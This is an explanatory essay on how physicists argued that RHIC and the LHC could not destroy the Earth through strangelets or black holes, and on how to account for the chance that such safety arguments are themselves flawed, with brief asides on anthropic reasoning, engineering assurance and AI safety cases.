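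In the first version of its report, the panel said that the disaster scenarios were "firmly excluded by existing empirical evidence, compelling theoretical arguments, or both". It described the two intermediate lunar cases in the table as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent converted these cases into upper bounds of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth. Few people would be comfortable with a risk that might be as high as 1 in 10,000, and Kent suspected that the panel was confused. The panel had calculated 10,000 surviving lunar strangelets for each one at RHIC. It probably saw that ratio as a large safety factor because it had not converted it into a probability.

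Kent's criticisms led to a revision, and by July 2000 Jaffe and colleagues had removed the phrase. Their lunar bounds had improved tenfold, mainly because they now allowed for strangelets breaking up at RHIC as well as on the Moon. Yet they relied on the bounds much less. They wrote that they did not consider the cosmic-ray analyses "central to the argument for safety at RHIC", and conceded that a worst-case approach left no "totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit". They had first offered earlier experiments that looked for strangelets and found none as relevant evidence, but now said that those experiments involved too few collisions to show that RHIC was safe. According to Kent, Brookhaven's website was still directing readers to the first version in April 2003.

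The panel defended this shift towards theory with its complaint about arbitrarily poor physics assumptions. It added that a loophole in a limit does not make a dangerous strangelet more likely. This is correct, because a loophole removes some evidence of safety without adding evidence of danger. Kent agreed that his loopholes did not affect the theoretical arguments.

Cosmic rays were attractive as evidence because they seemed to offer a check on the theory. But that check is weaker than it first appeared if physicists need the theory to decide which loopholes are too contrived to worry about. The panel admitted that it could only imperfectly predict how quarks behave in complicated situations, but argued that theory could still be trusted where it left a margin of many orders of magnitude. The margin was that large at least for strangelet production.

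### What RHIC's own collisions showed

The direct search found no strangelet candidates, but it was not very sensitive. In *Strangelet Search at the BNL Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider*, Abelev, Aggarwal and colleagues examined 61 million of the most head-on gold collisions from 2004. A strangelet with little charge for its mass would fly almost straight through the magnets into a small detector 18 metres away and leave a lot of energy in a narrow spot. For the heaviest strangelets they considered, the search put the rate below about one in two million head-on collisions. RHIC's planned programme would include about eight billion such collisions, so the limit alone would still allow more than 3,000 strangelets.

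Measurements of ordinary nuclei are more informative. Physicists at the same detector reported in *Observation of the antimatter helium-4 nucleus* (2011) that each extra proton or neutron makes a nucleus about 1,100 times rarer at RHIC. The panel had used a factor of 50, from the older accelerator, and had predicted that clusters would be harder to make at higher energies. Using 1,100 in the panel's calculation for a 20-baryon strangelet lowers the expected number by a further factor of about 10²⁴. This extrapolates from nuclei with up to four particles to a cluster of twenty, but the result could be wrong by a huge factor and still be reassuring.

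Higher energy does not make every cluster rarer, however. Each added particle made an antimatter nucleus about 1,600 times rarer at RHIC but only about 300 times rarer at the LHC, according to *Antinuclei in Heavy-Ion Collisions* (2018). In their 2008 review of the LHC, Ellis and colleagues had already used a formula for ordinary nuclei that implies a factor of about 300. Even with that factor, the probability of producing a nucleus of 20 particles is around 10⁻⁴⁹, and they expected strangelets to be rarer still.

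RHIC also provided evidence against the one proposed mechanism that might have made strangelets more likely at higher energies. Some theorists had suggested that a hot cloud of quarks could cool slowly from its surface, losing strange antiquarks faster than strange quarks, until a strangelet was left. This process requires a long-lived cloud with many more quarks than antiquarks. Ellis and colleagues reported that the cloud at RHIC flies apart within 10⁻²³ seconds, that its surplus of quarks is small, and that particles containing strange quarks and those containing strange antiquarks show no characteristic difference in how they form.

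Two of Kent's doubts about the lunar bound also look weaker now. RHIC has collided copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size, and the model that predicts the mix of particles from gold collisions works for copper too. The particles' measured speeds vary at least as widely as the panel had assumed for strangelets, which makes it more plausible that some strangelets would have come out slowly on the Moon. But these measurements are of ordinary particles, and strangelets might behave differently. The measurements also came from the collider whose safety was in question, so nobody could have used them to decide whether to switch it on.

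## Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider and the use of several arguments

The RHIC panel needed much less space for black holes than for strangelets, because ordinary gravity is far too weak to make one out of a few particles. Jaffe and colleagues imagined all the energy of a gold collision packed into a region about 10⁻¹⁵ centimetres in size and calculated

2GM ÷ Rc²

where M is the mass equivalent of the energy, R is the size of the region, G sets the strength of gravity and c is the speed of light. A black hole forms when the result reaches 1, and they got 10⁻²². (Their inputs actually give about 10⁻³³, so the slip made a black hole look more likely than it was.) A similar measure for the quantum effects of gravity came to 10⁻³⁴. Bigger machines would score higher, but they called values anywhere near 1 "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future.

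The calculation assumes that gravity follows the same law at tiny distances as it does between planets, which nobody had tested. In 1998 several theorists, including Nima Arkani-Hamed and Savas Dimopoulos, had proposed that space has extra dimensions too small to notice. Gravity, unlike the other forces, would spread into them, so it would seem weak at ordinary distances but be much stronger very close to a particle. The two 2001 papers on black holes at the LHC, one by Dimopoulos and Greg Landsberg and the other by Steven Giddings and Scott Thomas, were based on this proposal. The panel's verdict on RHIC still held, since each pair of protons or neutrons there collides with only 0.2 TeV, but the 2001 papers challenged its forecast about later machines two years after it was made.

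### Why the black holes should decay

CERN's first safety group, Blaizot and colleagues, answered the new worry by citing Hawking radiation. Stephen Hawking had predicted in the 1970s that black holes give off particles and shrink. In quantum theory, pairs of particles and antiparticles appear at the edge of a black hole, and sometimes one falls in while the other escapes. Small black holes should evaporate fastest, and one made at the LHC should last about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. But Ellis and colleagues acknowledged in 2008 that no experiment had been sensitive enough to detect the radiation directly.

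The doubts that surfaced in 2004 concerned a weak step in Hawking's derivation, which relies on vibrations of such high frequency that known physics may not apply. William Unruh and Ralf Schützhold, among others, suggested that the radiation might depend on the unknown physics at those frequencies.

Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical Implications of Hypothetical Stable TeV-Scale Black Holes*, defended the prediction that black holes would decay. Physicists had since reached the same result without the weak step. They also had a more general reason to expect decay, because if quarks can combine to make a black hole, nothing in quantum theory prevents the black hole from turning back into ordinary particles. Giddings and Mangano quoted an overview talk that described the derivation as "shaky" but the effect as "almost certainly right".

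They then assumed all of this was wrong and asked what would happen if the black holes never decayed. This was the main change from the earlier reviews. CERN's 2008 safety group, which included Mangano, based its treatment of stable black holes on the paper.

### The cosmic-ray sum and what it leaves out

If black holes might not decay, much more depends on the natural-experiment argument. Ellis and colleagues' figure of about 100,000 LHC programmes on Earth comes from a simple sum. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ cosmic rays with enough energy to match the LHC hit each square centimetre of the Earth every second. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres, and 4.5 billion years is about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds:

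5 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 5 × 10¹⁸ × 1.4 × 10¹⁷ = 3.5 × 10²²

Each of the two largest detectors should see a billion collisions a second for about ten million seconds a year. Over roughly ten years that comes to 10¹⁷, or 2 × 10¹⁷ for both:

3.5 × 10²² ÷ (2 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 180,000

They round this down. The Sun has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area and has been through about a billion LHC programmes.

The calculation treats every cosmic ray as a proton. An iron nucleus of the same energy is less effective because it shares that energy among 56 protons and neutrons. Giddings and Mangano's figures imply that even if all cosmic rays were iron, the Earth would still have undergone the equivalent of roughly a thousand LHC programmes.

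Speed is a much bigger problem than composition. A 14 TeV black hole made by a cosmic ray would move at within about one part in a hundred million of the speed of light. If it had no electric charge, it would interact with matter only through gravity, so it would hit about one particle on its way through the Earth and fly out the other side. It would need something like three million kilometres of rock to slow down, and the Sun could not stop it either.

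Most black holes made at the LHC would also move fast enough to escape the Earth's gravity, but a few might not. So the Earth's survival is almost no evidence against this particular danger, however many cosmic rays have hit the planet.

The simple cosmic-ray argument does work for magnetic monopoles. These are hypothetical particles with only one magnetic pole, and in some theories they could destroy one proton after another. The Earth would stop any monopoles that cosmic rays produced, whatever their speed, so its survival shows that monopoles are either harmless or not produced. The 2003 group had instead calculated that a monopole would destroy only about a microgram of matter before it left the Earth. Ellis and colleagues added the cosmic-ray argument, which does not depend on that calculation.

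### Charged black holes

The calculation also works for electrically charged black holes. Most would start out charged, because they form from charged quarks. Physicists know how a fast charged object loses energy in matter, and the loss does not depend on what is inside the object. Giddings and Mangano calculated that the Earth would stop a black hole with a single unit of charge if its mass was below about 7 TeV, and that the Sun would stop one with a mass of well over 100 TeV. If the LHC could make stable charged black holes, billions of them would already have collected inside the Earth and the Sun.

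A dangerous black hole would therefore have to lose its charge. It could do so by the Schwinger mechanism, in which a strong electric field creates pairs of charged particles and the black hole absorbs the ones that cancel its charge. This mechanism relies on much the same quantum principles as Hawking radiation. The black hole would be dangerous only if the Schwinger mechanism worked and Hawking radiation did not, and Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which that happens. They did not quite rule it out, because the Schwinger mechanism operates outside the edge of the black hole while Hawking radiation involves the edge itself.

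The CERN Scientific Policy Committee described the conditions for a dangerous black hole as "increasingly unlikely". Gravity would have to become strong within the LHC's range, the black hole would have to fail to decay, and the Schwinger mechanism would still have to work.

These arguments are related in a way that strengthens the case for safety. A mistake in quantum theory that kept black holes from evaporating would probably also keep them charged, and the survival of the Earth and the Sun is already evidence that charged black holes are not dangerous. For strangelets, by contrast, one mistake about a model parameter could have weakened two of the panel's arguments at once.

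### Neutral black holes in the Earth

Giddings and Mangano then assumed that stable, neutral black holes exist and that the Earth traps some of them. A trapped black hole would at first absorb one nucleus at a time, and only when its pull exceeded the electric forces holding the nucleus in place. Once its reach was wider than an atom, matter would flow into it like a fluid. Its growth would depend on how strongly it attracts matter from a distance, so they did not need to know what happens inside it.

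How fast a black hole would grow depends partly on the crossover radius, the distance at which gravity changes from its strong, extra-dimensional form to the ordinary one. This radius is measured in ångströms (Å), each about the size of an atom. If the radius is small, ordinary gravity takes over while the black hole is still tiny, and it then grows extremely slowly. A larger radius gives the black hole more time to grow under strong gravity.

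With eight or more dimensions, counting time as one, the black hole's growth would take around 100 billion years, while the Sun has only about five billion years left. After many billions of years, the black hole would weigh only about 100,000 tonnes and could give off at most about 300 kilowatts, roughly the power of a sports car's engine. With seven dimensions, growth would take between 6 and 80 billion years.

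Five or six dimensions are more worrying, because a black hole might then consume the Earth within tens of thousands of years. Some theories also have warped extra dimensions, which change the crossover radius. To cover all these cases, Giddings and Mangano state their result in terms of that radius. They conclude that the Earth is safe for the rest of its natural life if the radius is below about 200 Å.

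### The survival of white dwarfs

For larger radii they turned to white dwarfs, burnt-out stars that pack the mass of the Sun into a ball the size of the Earth. The argument has to show that cosmic rays reach such a star, that they make enough black holes there, and that the star can stop them. It must also show that the black holes would then destroy the star in less time than observed white dwarfs have existed.

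Strong magnetic fields reduce the energy of incoming cosmic rays, so only stars with weak fields can serve as evidence. Giddings and Mangano calculated that such a star would trap more than 5,000 black holes in ten million years, even if every cosmic ray were iron. To stop the heaviest black hole the LHC could make in six dimensions, a star would need 6.5 × 10¹⁵ grams of matter per square centimetre along the black hole's path. A white dwarf as heavy as the Sun has twice that much along its diameter.

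If the crossover radius is 15 Å or more, a black hole trapped in a white dwarf would consume it within about five million years, or 80 million years in the most pessimistic estimate for seven dimensions. Eight suitable white dwarfs have survived longer than this, with ages from about 100 million to 2.5 billion years. Stable neutral black holes therefore cannot exist if the crossover radius is above about 15 Å.

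The two limits overlap:

| Crossover radius | Growth inside the Earth | White dwarfs |
|---|---|---|
| Below 15 Å | Too slow to matter | No firm limit |
| 15 to 200 Å | Too slow to matter | Would already be gone |
| Above 200 Å | Could be fast enough to matter | Would already be gone |

In their formula for warped dimensions, growth time is inversely proportional to the crossover radius and about 19,000 times longer in the Earth than in a white dwarf. At 15 Å, that gives five million years for the white dwarf and about 95 billion for the Earth. At 200 Å, it gives less than 400,000 years for the white dwarf and about seven billion for the Earth. Growth in the Earth could be up to 13 times faster than they calculated without opening a gap between the two limits.

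The real margin is probably wider, because they assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in stars. Both assumptions are pessimistic, since a white dwarf's survival is stronger evidence of safety if black holes grow quickly inside it. For the Earth, they assumed that a black hole swallows the whole of every nucleus it captures. For the stars, they assumed iron cosmic rays, inefficient production and black holes that are hard to stop. Where gravity is changing from its strong form to its ordinary one, they let a black hole in a star grow only as fast as ordinary gravity allows. A real black hole would obey the same laws in both places, so it could hardly match both sets of assumptions.

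Neutron stars are denser than white dwarfs and would stop practically any black hole. A black hole could consume a neutron star within about ten million years, even in the theories with eight or more dimensions, which white dwarfs cannot test. But neutron stars' magnetic fields keep out most of the cosmic rays that could make black holes. Giddings and Mangano suggested that cosmic rays could make neutral black holes in a companion star, which could then reach the neutron star, or that high-energy neutrinos could make them on the neutron star's surface. These arguments depend on what cosmic rays consist of and on neutrinos that nobody had yet detected at the necessary energies. The Scientific Policy Committee found the assumptions highly plausible but in need of confirmation.

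France's nuclear safety authority asked for its own review of CERN's work. Blaizot, Chardin and colleagues agreed in *Rapport sur la sûreté du Large Hadron Collider* that the LHC was safe, though Blaizot had also worked on CERN's 2003 report. Oddly, their short explanation of the case of neutral black holes relies on neutron stars, where the evidence was less certain, and does not mention white dwarfs.

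The Scientific Policy Committee said that the 2008 work replaced some of the earlier theoretical ideas with "irrefutable observational data". That is a little too strong, because although astronomers can measure the ages of white dwarfs, only a long calculation about an object nobody has seen connects those ages to the safety of the LHC. The calculations for the Earth and for the stars also came from the same two physicists and share many formulas, so one error could affect both. Still, the safety case no longer depended on Hawking radiation, the part critics had questioned.

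### Plaga's objection

The 2008 case covered black holes that evaporate at once and black holes that never evaporate. In August of that year Rainer Plaga, a German astrophysicist, objected that a black hole might instead evaporate slowly and grow inside the Earth until it gave off a dangerous amount of radiation. He argued that the survival of white dwarfs would not rule this out. Giddings and Mangano replied within three weeks that his calculation was inconsistent, which Plaga disputed.

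Their original paper had already considered a related possibility, that radiation from a growing black hole would push matter away and slow the black hole's growth. This could weaken the white-dwarf argument, because black holes might then take too long to destroy the stars. They found no evidence of this effect, and argued that it would be at least as likely to occur in the Earth, where it would slow growth too. A group of black holes radiating that strongly would also interfere with how white dwarfs cool.

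Plaga's question was reasonable even if his calculation was wrong. Ruling out two extremes does not rule out everything between them, so reviewers who work from extreme cases also have to check the cases in between.

### More powerful colliders

The Scientific Policy Committee considered the white-dwarf argument entirely valid for the LHC, but wrote that it "would need further work" before anyone could apply it to colliders of much higher energy. In the French review, Blaizot and colleagues wrote that many of the safety arguments would need revising for beams with about 30 times the LHC's energy. The cosmic-ray energy needed to match a collider rises with the square of the collision energy, so matching such beams would take cosmic rays 900 times as energetic as those needed for the LHC, or about 10²⁰ eV, close to the highest energy anyone has recorded.

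The white-dwarf argument becomes unreliable well before that, because heavier and faster black holes can pass through the star. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, redid the analysis for a proton collider with about seven times the LHC's collision energy. They too assumed that black holes do not evaporate. They ruled out stable charged black holes, and found that with seven or more dimensions, growth in the Earth would again take longer than the lifetime of the solar system. With five dimensions, black holes could be a problem only if the warping were very precisely tuned.

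Black holes were harder to rule out in six dimensions. White dwarfs exclude stable neutral ones only if gravity becomes strong below 7.3 TeV, but the collider might be able to make them if that happens anywhere up to about 14 TeV. Better data on cosmic rays would hardly improve the white-dwarf limit, because the black holes would still escape from the star. Sokolov and Pshirkov called the remaining range "some loophole", and by their formulas a black hole in it would need at least two million years to consume the Earth. The loophole is narrow, since it also requires black holes that never evaporate yet lose their charge.

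They also found that Giddings and Mangano's method undercounts the black holes the Earth would trap, by up to half for the larger machine. This does not affect the LHC result, because Giddings and Mangano had assumed some would be trapped.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have closed the loophole. *Microscopic Black Hole Events in Future Hadron Colliders* (2024) considers what a 100 TeV machine might detect. It discusses safety in a few sentences and cites the reassuring result for more than six dimensions.

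There is still time to do the work, because the machine in question is the second stage of CERN's proposed Future Circular Collider. *Future circular collider feasibility study report* (Benedikt, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a proton collider that would follow one for electrons and positrons. CERN's council backed the electron stage as its preferred next project in May 2026 and expects to make a final decision in 2028, according to *CERN Council Decides on Strategy Update* (heise online, 2026). The French review said that very intense, very high-energy electron or muon machines would need their own safety arguments, but the electron stage would run at much lower energies than the LHC.

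Observations of neutrinos might eventually settle the matter. Sokolov and Pshirkov thought that neutrinos striking neutron stars could provide a robust limit once telescopes detected them at high enough energies. Ettengruber and Herrera (2025), in *New Tests of Low-Scale Quantum Gravity with Cosmic-Ray Collisions*, used neutrinos from a distant galaxy to test for strong gravity directly. Their present data show only that gravity does not become strong below about 0.3 TeV, a weaker limit than the LHC's 3.5 TeV or so. But they estimate that future data could raise their limit to 200 TeV, and if gravity is still weak at that energy, a 100 TeV collider could not make black holes.

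## The chance that a safety argument is itself wrong

The collider physicists' bounds all depend on the arguments behind them. If a panel puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, an estimate of the overall chance must also account for the possibility that the panel's argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues do this with a short formula.

Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound, so that ¬A means it is flawed. The argument must be one or the other, so:

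P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and ¬A)

The chance that two things are both true is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. Writing P(X|A) for the probability of X given A:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A)

The panel supplies only P(X|A). Ord and colleagues suppose that its argument looks very solid, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, and that even a flawed argument leaves only a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe:

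P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The answer is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the panel's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so it would hardly change if the panel had reported one in a trillion or called the catastrophe impossible. The allowance for error matters only when the reported probability is very small. It would barely change a reported risk of 10%.

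### Errors of theory, model and calculation

An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. To estimate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, astronomers start from a general theory of gravity. They build a model from the asteroid's position, speed and mass, and decide whether to include the pull of other planets. Then they do the sums. If T, M and C mean that the theory, the model and the calculations are each good enough for the purpose:

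P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

A model is less likely to be sound if the theory behind it is wrong, but the calculations can be correct either way.

Ord and colleagues' example of a model failure is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1 March 1954. The designers at Los Alamos, expert physicists who knew the stakes were high, predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out the break-up of lithium-7, which supplied much of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, where it killed a member of the crew.

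Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was closer to a failure of theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. Colliders are especially exposed to this kind of error because, as Johnson notes, judging their safety may require the physics they are supposed to discover. Ord and colleagues cite, as an example of a calculation error, the Mars probe NASA lost in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

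### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues took their error rates mostly from medicine. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers in every 100,000. One statistical model suggested the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. In hospitals, a typical study found errors in about 5% of drug administrations, and 15 to 40% of those errors involved the dose, which gives a dosing error rate of 1 to 2%. Ord and colleagues assumed that risk analysts are more careful than busy hospital staff and suggested an error rate of about 1 in 1,000 for each simple calculation.

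These figures apply only roughly to physics. Ord and colleagues accept that the hard sciences may have fewer errors, and some of the retractions were for misconduct. But journals never retract most flawed papers, so the rate of serious flaws could well be higher than the retraction rate.

The collider papers are better evidence, though there are few of them. The RHIC panel made two or three numerical mistakes, one of them by a factor of about 10¹¹, and Dar and colleagues drew a wrong conclusion from their own bound. On this record, mistakes are much more common than one per thousand papers. None reversed a verdict, because the margins were huge or the mistake made the danger look greater than it was. The formula requires the chance of an error large enough to destroy the conclusion, which neither retractions nor drug charts measure. The panel's forecast about black holes at later colliders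 did fail, because of its assumption about gravity.

### The thirty steps of the supernova argument

Dar and colleagues' argument from exploding stars put the risk from strangelets at RHIC below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in it. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a modelling or calculation error, the chance of at least one error is:

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)³⁰ ≈ 0.003

That is 0.3%, more than a million times the bound. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in a single step would far exceed the bound.

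But 0.3% is the chance that the argument is flawed, not the chance of a disaster. The yearly chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below about 7 × 10⁻⁷ for the error term to be no larger than the bound. Many physicists would probably accept a figure that low, because they have separate theoretical reasons to think that RHIC cannot make dangerous strangelets. In that case, those reasons provide most of the reassurance, and the supernova bound adds much less than one would expect from such a small number.

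The calculation also assumes that any error would invalidate the bound. But a tenfold error in one of the 30 steps might only raise it to 2 × 10⁻⁸.

### What survival can show

Five years after RHIC began running, Tegmark and Bostrom's *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005) described a modelling error in the natural-experiment argument. Checking the arithmetic would not have found it. Observers always find that their own planet has survived, because nobody is left to observe a destroyed one. Even if a collapse of empty space typically sterilised each region every 10,000 years, the few survivors would look back on a long and peaceful history. Tegmark and Bostrom argued that Earth's survival alone therefore proves little.

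To assess the risk from strangelets and black holes, they looked at objects whose destruction would not have killed us. The other planets in the solar system are intact, and so are many stars more than ten billion years old. The collider arguments based on supernovae and white dwarfs use the same kind of evidence, so this selection effect hardly weakens them.

The risk that empty space will collapse is harder to estimate, because nobody could see a collapse and survive. Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If collapses strike a region at random, once every τ years on average, the chance that it lasts until time t is e^(−t/τ). If τ were 1.1 billion years, a region would be about a hundred times more likely to last 4 billion years than 9.1 billion, so most surviving observers would live on planets that formed early. The time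 observers then take to evolve makes no difference, because it reduces both chances by the same factor.

Tegmark and Bostrom multiplied an existing estimate of when habitable planets formed by this chance of survival. If τ were below 1.1 billion years, fewer than one observer in a thousand would live on a planet that formed as late as the Earth. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes happen no more than about once in a billion years. They also took from the RHIC panel's report that nature would trigger them at least a thousand times as often as a collider:

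10⁻⁹ a year × 10⁻³ = 10⁻¹² a year

Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, found a "fundamental error" in the first version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper, which was itself a correction of an earlier argument. The Earth's formation date is informative only if the catastrophe would also have stopped planets from forming in the region. An asteroid cannot destroy a planet that does not exist yet, and a strangelet that arrived early would probably not stay in the area. If the danger begins only when a planet forms, early and late planets are equally likely to survive, so the date is no evidence about the risk. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom rely on the date mainly for the collapse of empty space, and they thank Kent for spotting loopholes.

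Kent also argued that, on the panel's most cautious assumptions, natural collisions might outnumber those in colliders by as little as ten to one, which would weaken the bound to 10⁻¹⁰ a year. For the collapse of empty space, both this ratio and the one behind the 10⁻¹² bound look far too low. The panel's count of collisions in our past light cone implies a ratio of around 10¹⁵, even after allowing for the rarity of gold, so 10⁻¹² is probably much too pessimistic for that scenario.

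### Later work on observer selection

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) extended the worry to asteroids and supervolcanoes. They argued that the historical record systematically underestimates the frequency of catastrophes that kill all observers.

The size of the selection effect depends on how observers arise. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) estimated from our species' 200,000 years of survival that the natural risk of extinction is below 1 in 14,000 a year. If the ability to do science came from a single chance event, allowing for the selection effect changes their bounds by less than a factor of two. This is because, in a very dangerous world, a species that developed science would have done so quickly and would see only a short history behind it. The bias becomes severe if science always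 takes a fixed and very long time to develop, which they found implausible.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no correction is needed. Thomas imagines Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars, both studying the Earth's record of eruptions. Only Jill could have seen life on Earth die out, but they both know the same facts about the Earth. Jill can clearly treat its long survival as evidence that deadly eruptions are rare, and Thomas sees no reason why Jack should conclude anything different.

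How much our survival reveals about the risk of catastrophe depends on what we count as the evidence. In a large enough universe, some observers would survive even frequent catastrophes, so the existence of observers is weak evidence of how frequent catastrophes are. The survival of this particular planet is much more informative, and Thomas thinks we should use that instead. He acknowledges that the underlying question of how people should reason about which observer they are remains contentious. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, is more sceptical of the whole approach and sees no reason to privilege observers over other physical patterns unless observers are metaphysically special.

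The dispute makes little difference to colliders. At 95% confidence, Tegmark and Bostrom's method gives at least 2.5 billion years between collapses of empty space, while Thomas gets 4.5 billion without correcting for the selection effect. The two methods differ by less than a factor of two for this scenario, although *A Pin and a Balloon* lists collider catastrophes among the risks that the selection effect may have led people to underestimate.

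### Objections to the formula

A possible flaw in a safety argument should raise our estimate of the chance of catastrophe, even though uncertainty could lower a probability as well as raise it. Ord and colleagues reason that one in a billion is so low that practically any other value would be higher. The essay *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* explains more usefully that a flaw takes us back towards what we would have believed without the argument. If a model gives a candidate a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning an election and then turns out to have a bug, we return to something like 50%. Likewise, someone who is 99% sure that the cosmic-ray argument is sound can use it to reduce their estimate at most a hundredfold, however many collisions it is based on.

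The essay makes an exception for lotteries. If a lottery has a billion players, we would give any one of them a one-in-a-billion chance of winning by default, so a flaw in our reasoning is no reason to raise that estimate. Colliders fall between the election and the lottery. People who already thought a new machine was extremely unlikely to destroy the Earth have little reason to worry more if the safety argument fails.

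This makes P(X|¬A) very important, and nobody knows its value. In Ord and colleagues' example, lowering it from one in a thousand to one in a million would lower the total probability of catastrophe from about one in a million to two in a billion. They admit that they have very little idea what the value should be for the LHC, but argue that anyone who relies on a low one should justify it. That is fair, although a high value needs justification too.

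Engineers who assess safety-critical software have a partial solution. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, start from the "inevitability of uncertainty" about any safety claim. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) recommended backup claims, which are weaker claims that would still hold if the main one failed. Suppose we are 99.9% sure that the chance of an accident is at most 10⁻⁷. If we knew nothing about the remaining 0.1%, we would have to allow for certain disaster there, and the overall bound would be about 10⁻³. Now suppose other evidence makes us 99.9999% sure that the chance is at most 10⁻⁴. The bound becomes:

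10⁻⁷ + 0.001 × 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁶

The backup claim is a thousand times weaker than the main one, yet it improves the overall bound more than 800-fold.

Another objection is that the method would rule out everything with a plausible mechanism for disaster, since any argument could be wrong. But Ord and colleagues require only that the risk from a possible error be small compared with the stakes, not that it be zero. They also apply the method to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and we should accept the panel's estimate of one in a billion, rather than theirs of one in a million. The combined estimate is still 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, which is a hundred times the panel's figure.

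### When a second argument helps

A second argument can shrink the error term. The chance that both arguments fail is:

P(¬A₁ and ¬A₂) = P(¬A₁) × P(¬A₂|¬A₁)

If two safety arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw and the flaws are unrelated, both fail one time in a million. If half the errors that ruin the first argument also ruin the second, both fail one time in 2,000. If all of them do, the second argument adds nothing. The LHC's layered safety case was persuasive largely because the white-dwarf calculation did not depend on black holes evaporating through Hawking radiation.

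Safety arguments are rarely completely independent of each other. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled a safety system supported by two arguments, a test that found no failures and a formal check that the software met its specification. A mistake in the specification could undermine both, because the people judging the test results might share it. In one fairly plausible example, adding the second argument cut the doubt to a third of its original level, a useful reduction but far smaller than multiplying the doubts together would suggest. They warn against assuming that two arguments that each deserve 90% confidence together justify 99%. In some versions of their model, a fully favourable second argument even lowered confidence in the claim, though they do not know whether this happens when real experts judge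 real systems.

Several reviews can miss the same flaw, as happened with the LHC's magnets. One exploded during a test in 2007, and Johnson recounts that four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002 had overlooked a simple balance of forces. If each review had an independent 10% chance of missing the flaw, the chance of all four missing it would be 1 in 10,000, so it seems more likely that the reviewers shared an assumption.

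The best kind of second argument depends on the error it is meant to catch. Having another group repeat the calculations will find mistakes in them, but both groups may be using the same wrong theory. Ord and colleagues also recommend finding different theories and models that lead to the same answer. To counter people's tendency to find what they hope to find, they suggest that one team assess the risk while another tries to show that the risk is real, and that the two repeatedly criticise each other's work. Kent did something like the second team's job for RHIC, but he was a volunteer, and his criticism came after the panel's first report.

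Shared errors have the opposite effect within a single chain of steps, where they lower the total chance of failure. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, describe two simple rules for claims that must all be true: multiplying the confidence in each if the claims are independent, or adding up the doubts as a worst case if they are not. For the 30 steps of the supernova argument, both rules put the total doubt at about 0.3%. If the same mistake lay behind every possible failure, the total would be 0.01%. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use, partly because some claims in an argument support each other, which should raise confidence.

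The same problem affects safety cases for AI, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines part of a case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, where the argument fails if any claim is false. It concludes that high confidence would be very hard to reach even in the individual claims, especially those about the future, and harder still in the whole argument. Several different arguments for the same claim might help, but much less if they all depend on the same tests of the same model.

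## How small a chance of catastrophe is acceptable

Even when the probability of a catastrophe is perfectly reliable, someone still has to decide whether it is small enough to go ahead. The earliest recorded limit seems to come from the American atomic bomb project in the Second World War. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leading physicists, reportedly said he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the world had been above three in a million.

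### Setting fire to the atmosphere

During the war, physicists discussed the danger that a nuclear explosion would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to heat the surrounding air until the whole atmosphere burned. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the calculation in a secret Los Alamos report dated August 1946, a year after the first test.

Such a reaction can spread only if each newly heated region of air produces energy faster than it loses it. The three deliberately overestimated production by assuming that nitrogen nuclei reacted practically every time they touched. Hot electrons lose energy as radiation, which escapes because air is transparent. Even with that assumption about production, the calculated losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin narrowed as the air got hotter, but reaching the temperatures where it was narrowest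 would have taken far bigger bombs than anyone was then planning. Even at those temperatures, light scattering off the hot electrons, an effect that Compton himself had discovered, would carry away additional energy.

*Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* concluded that it was "unreasonable to expect" a nitrogen fusion reaction to spread through the air. But it acknowledged a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and recommended further work because its argument was complex and had little experimental support.

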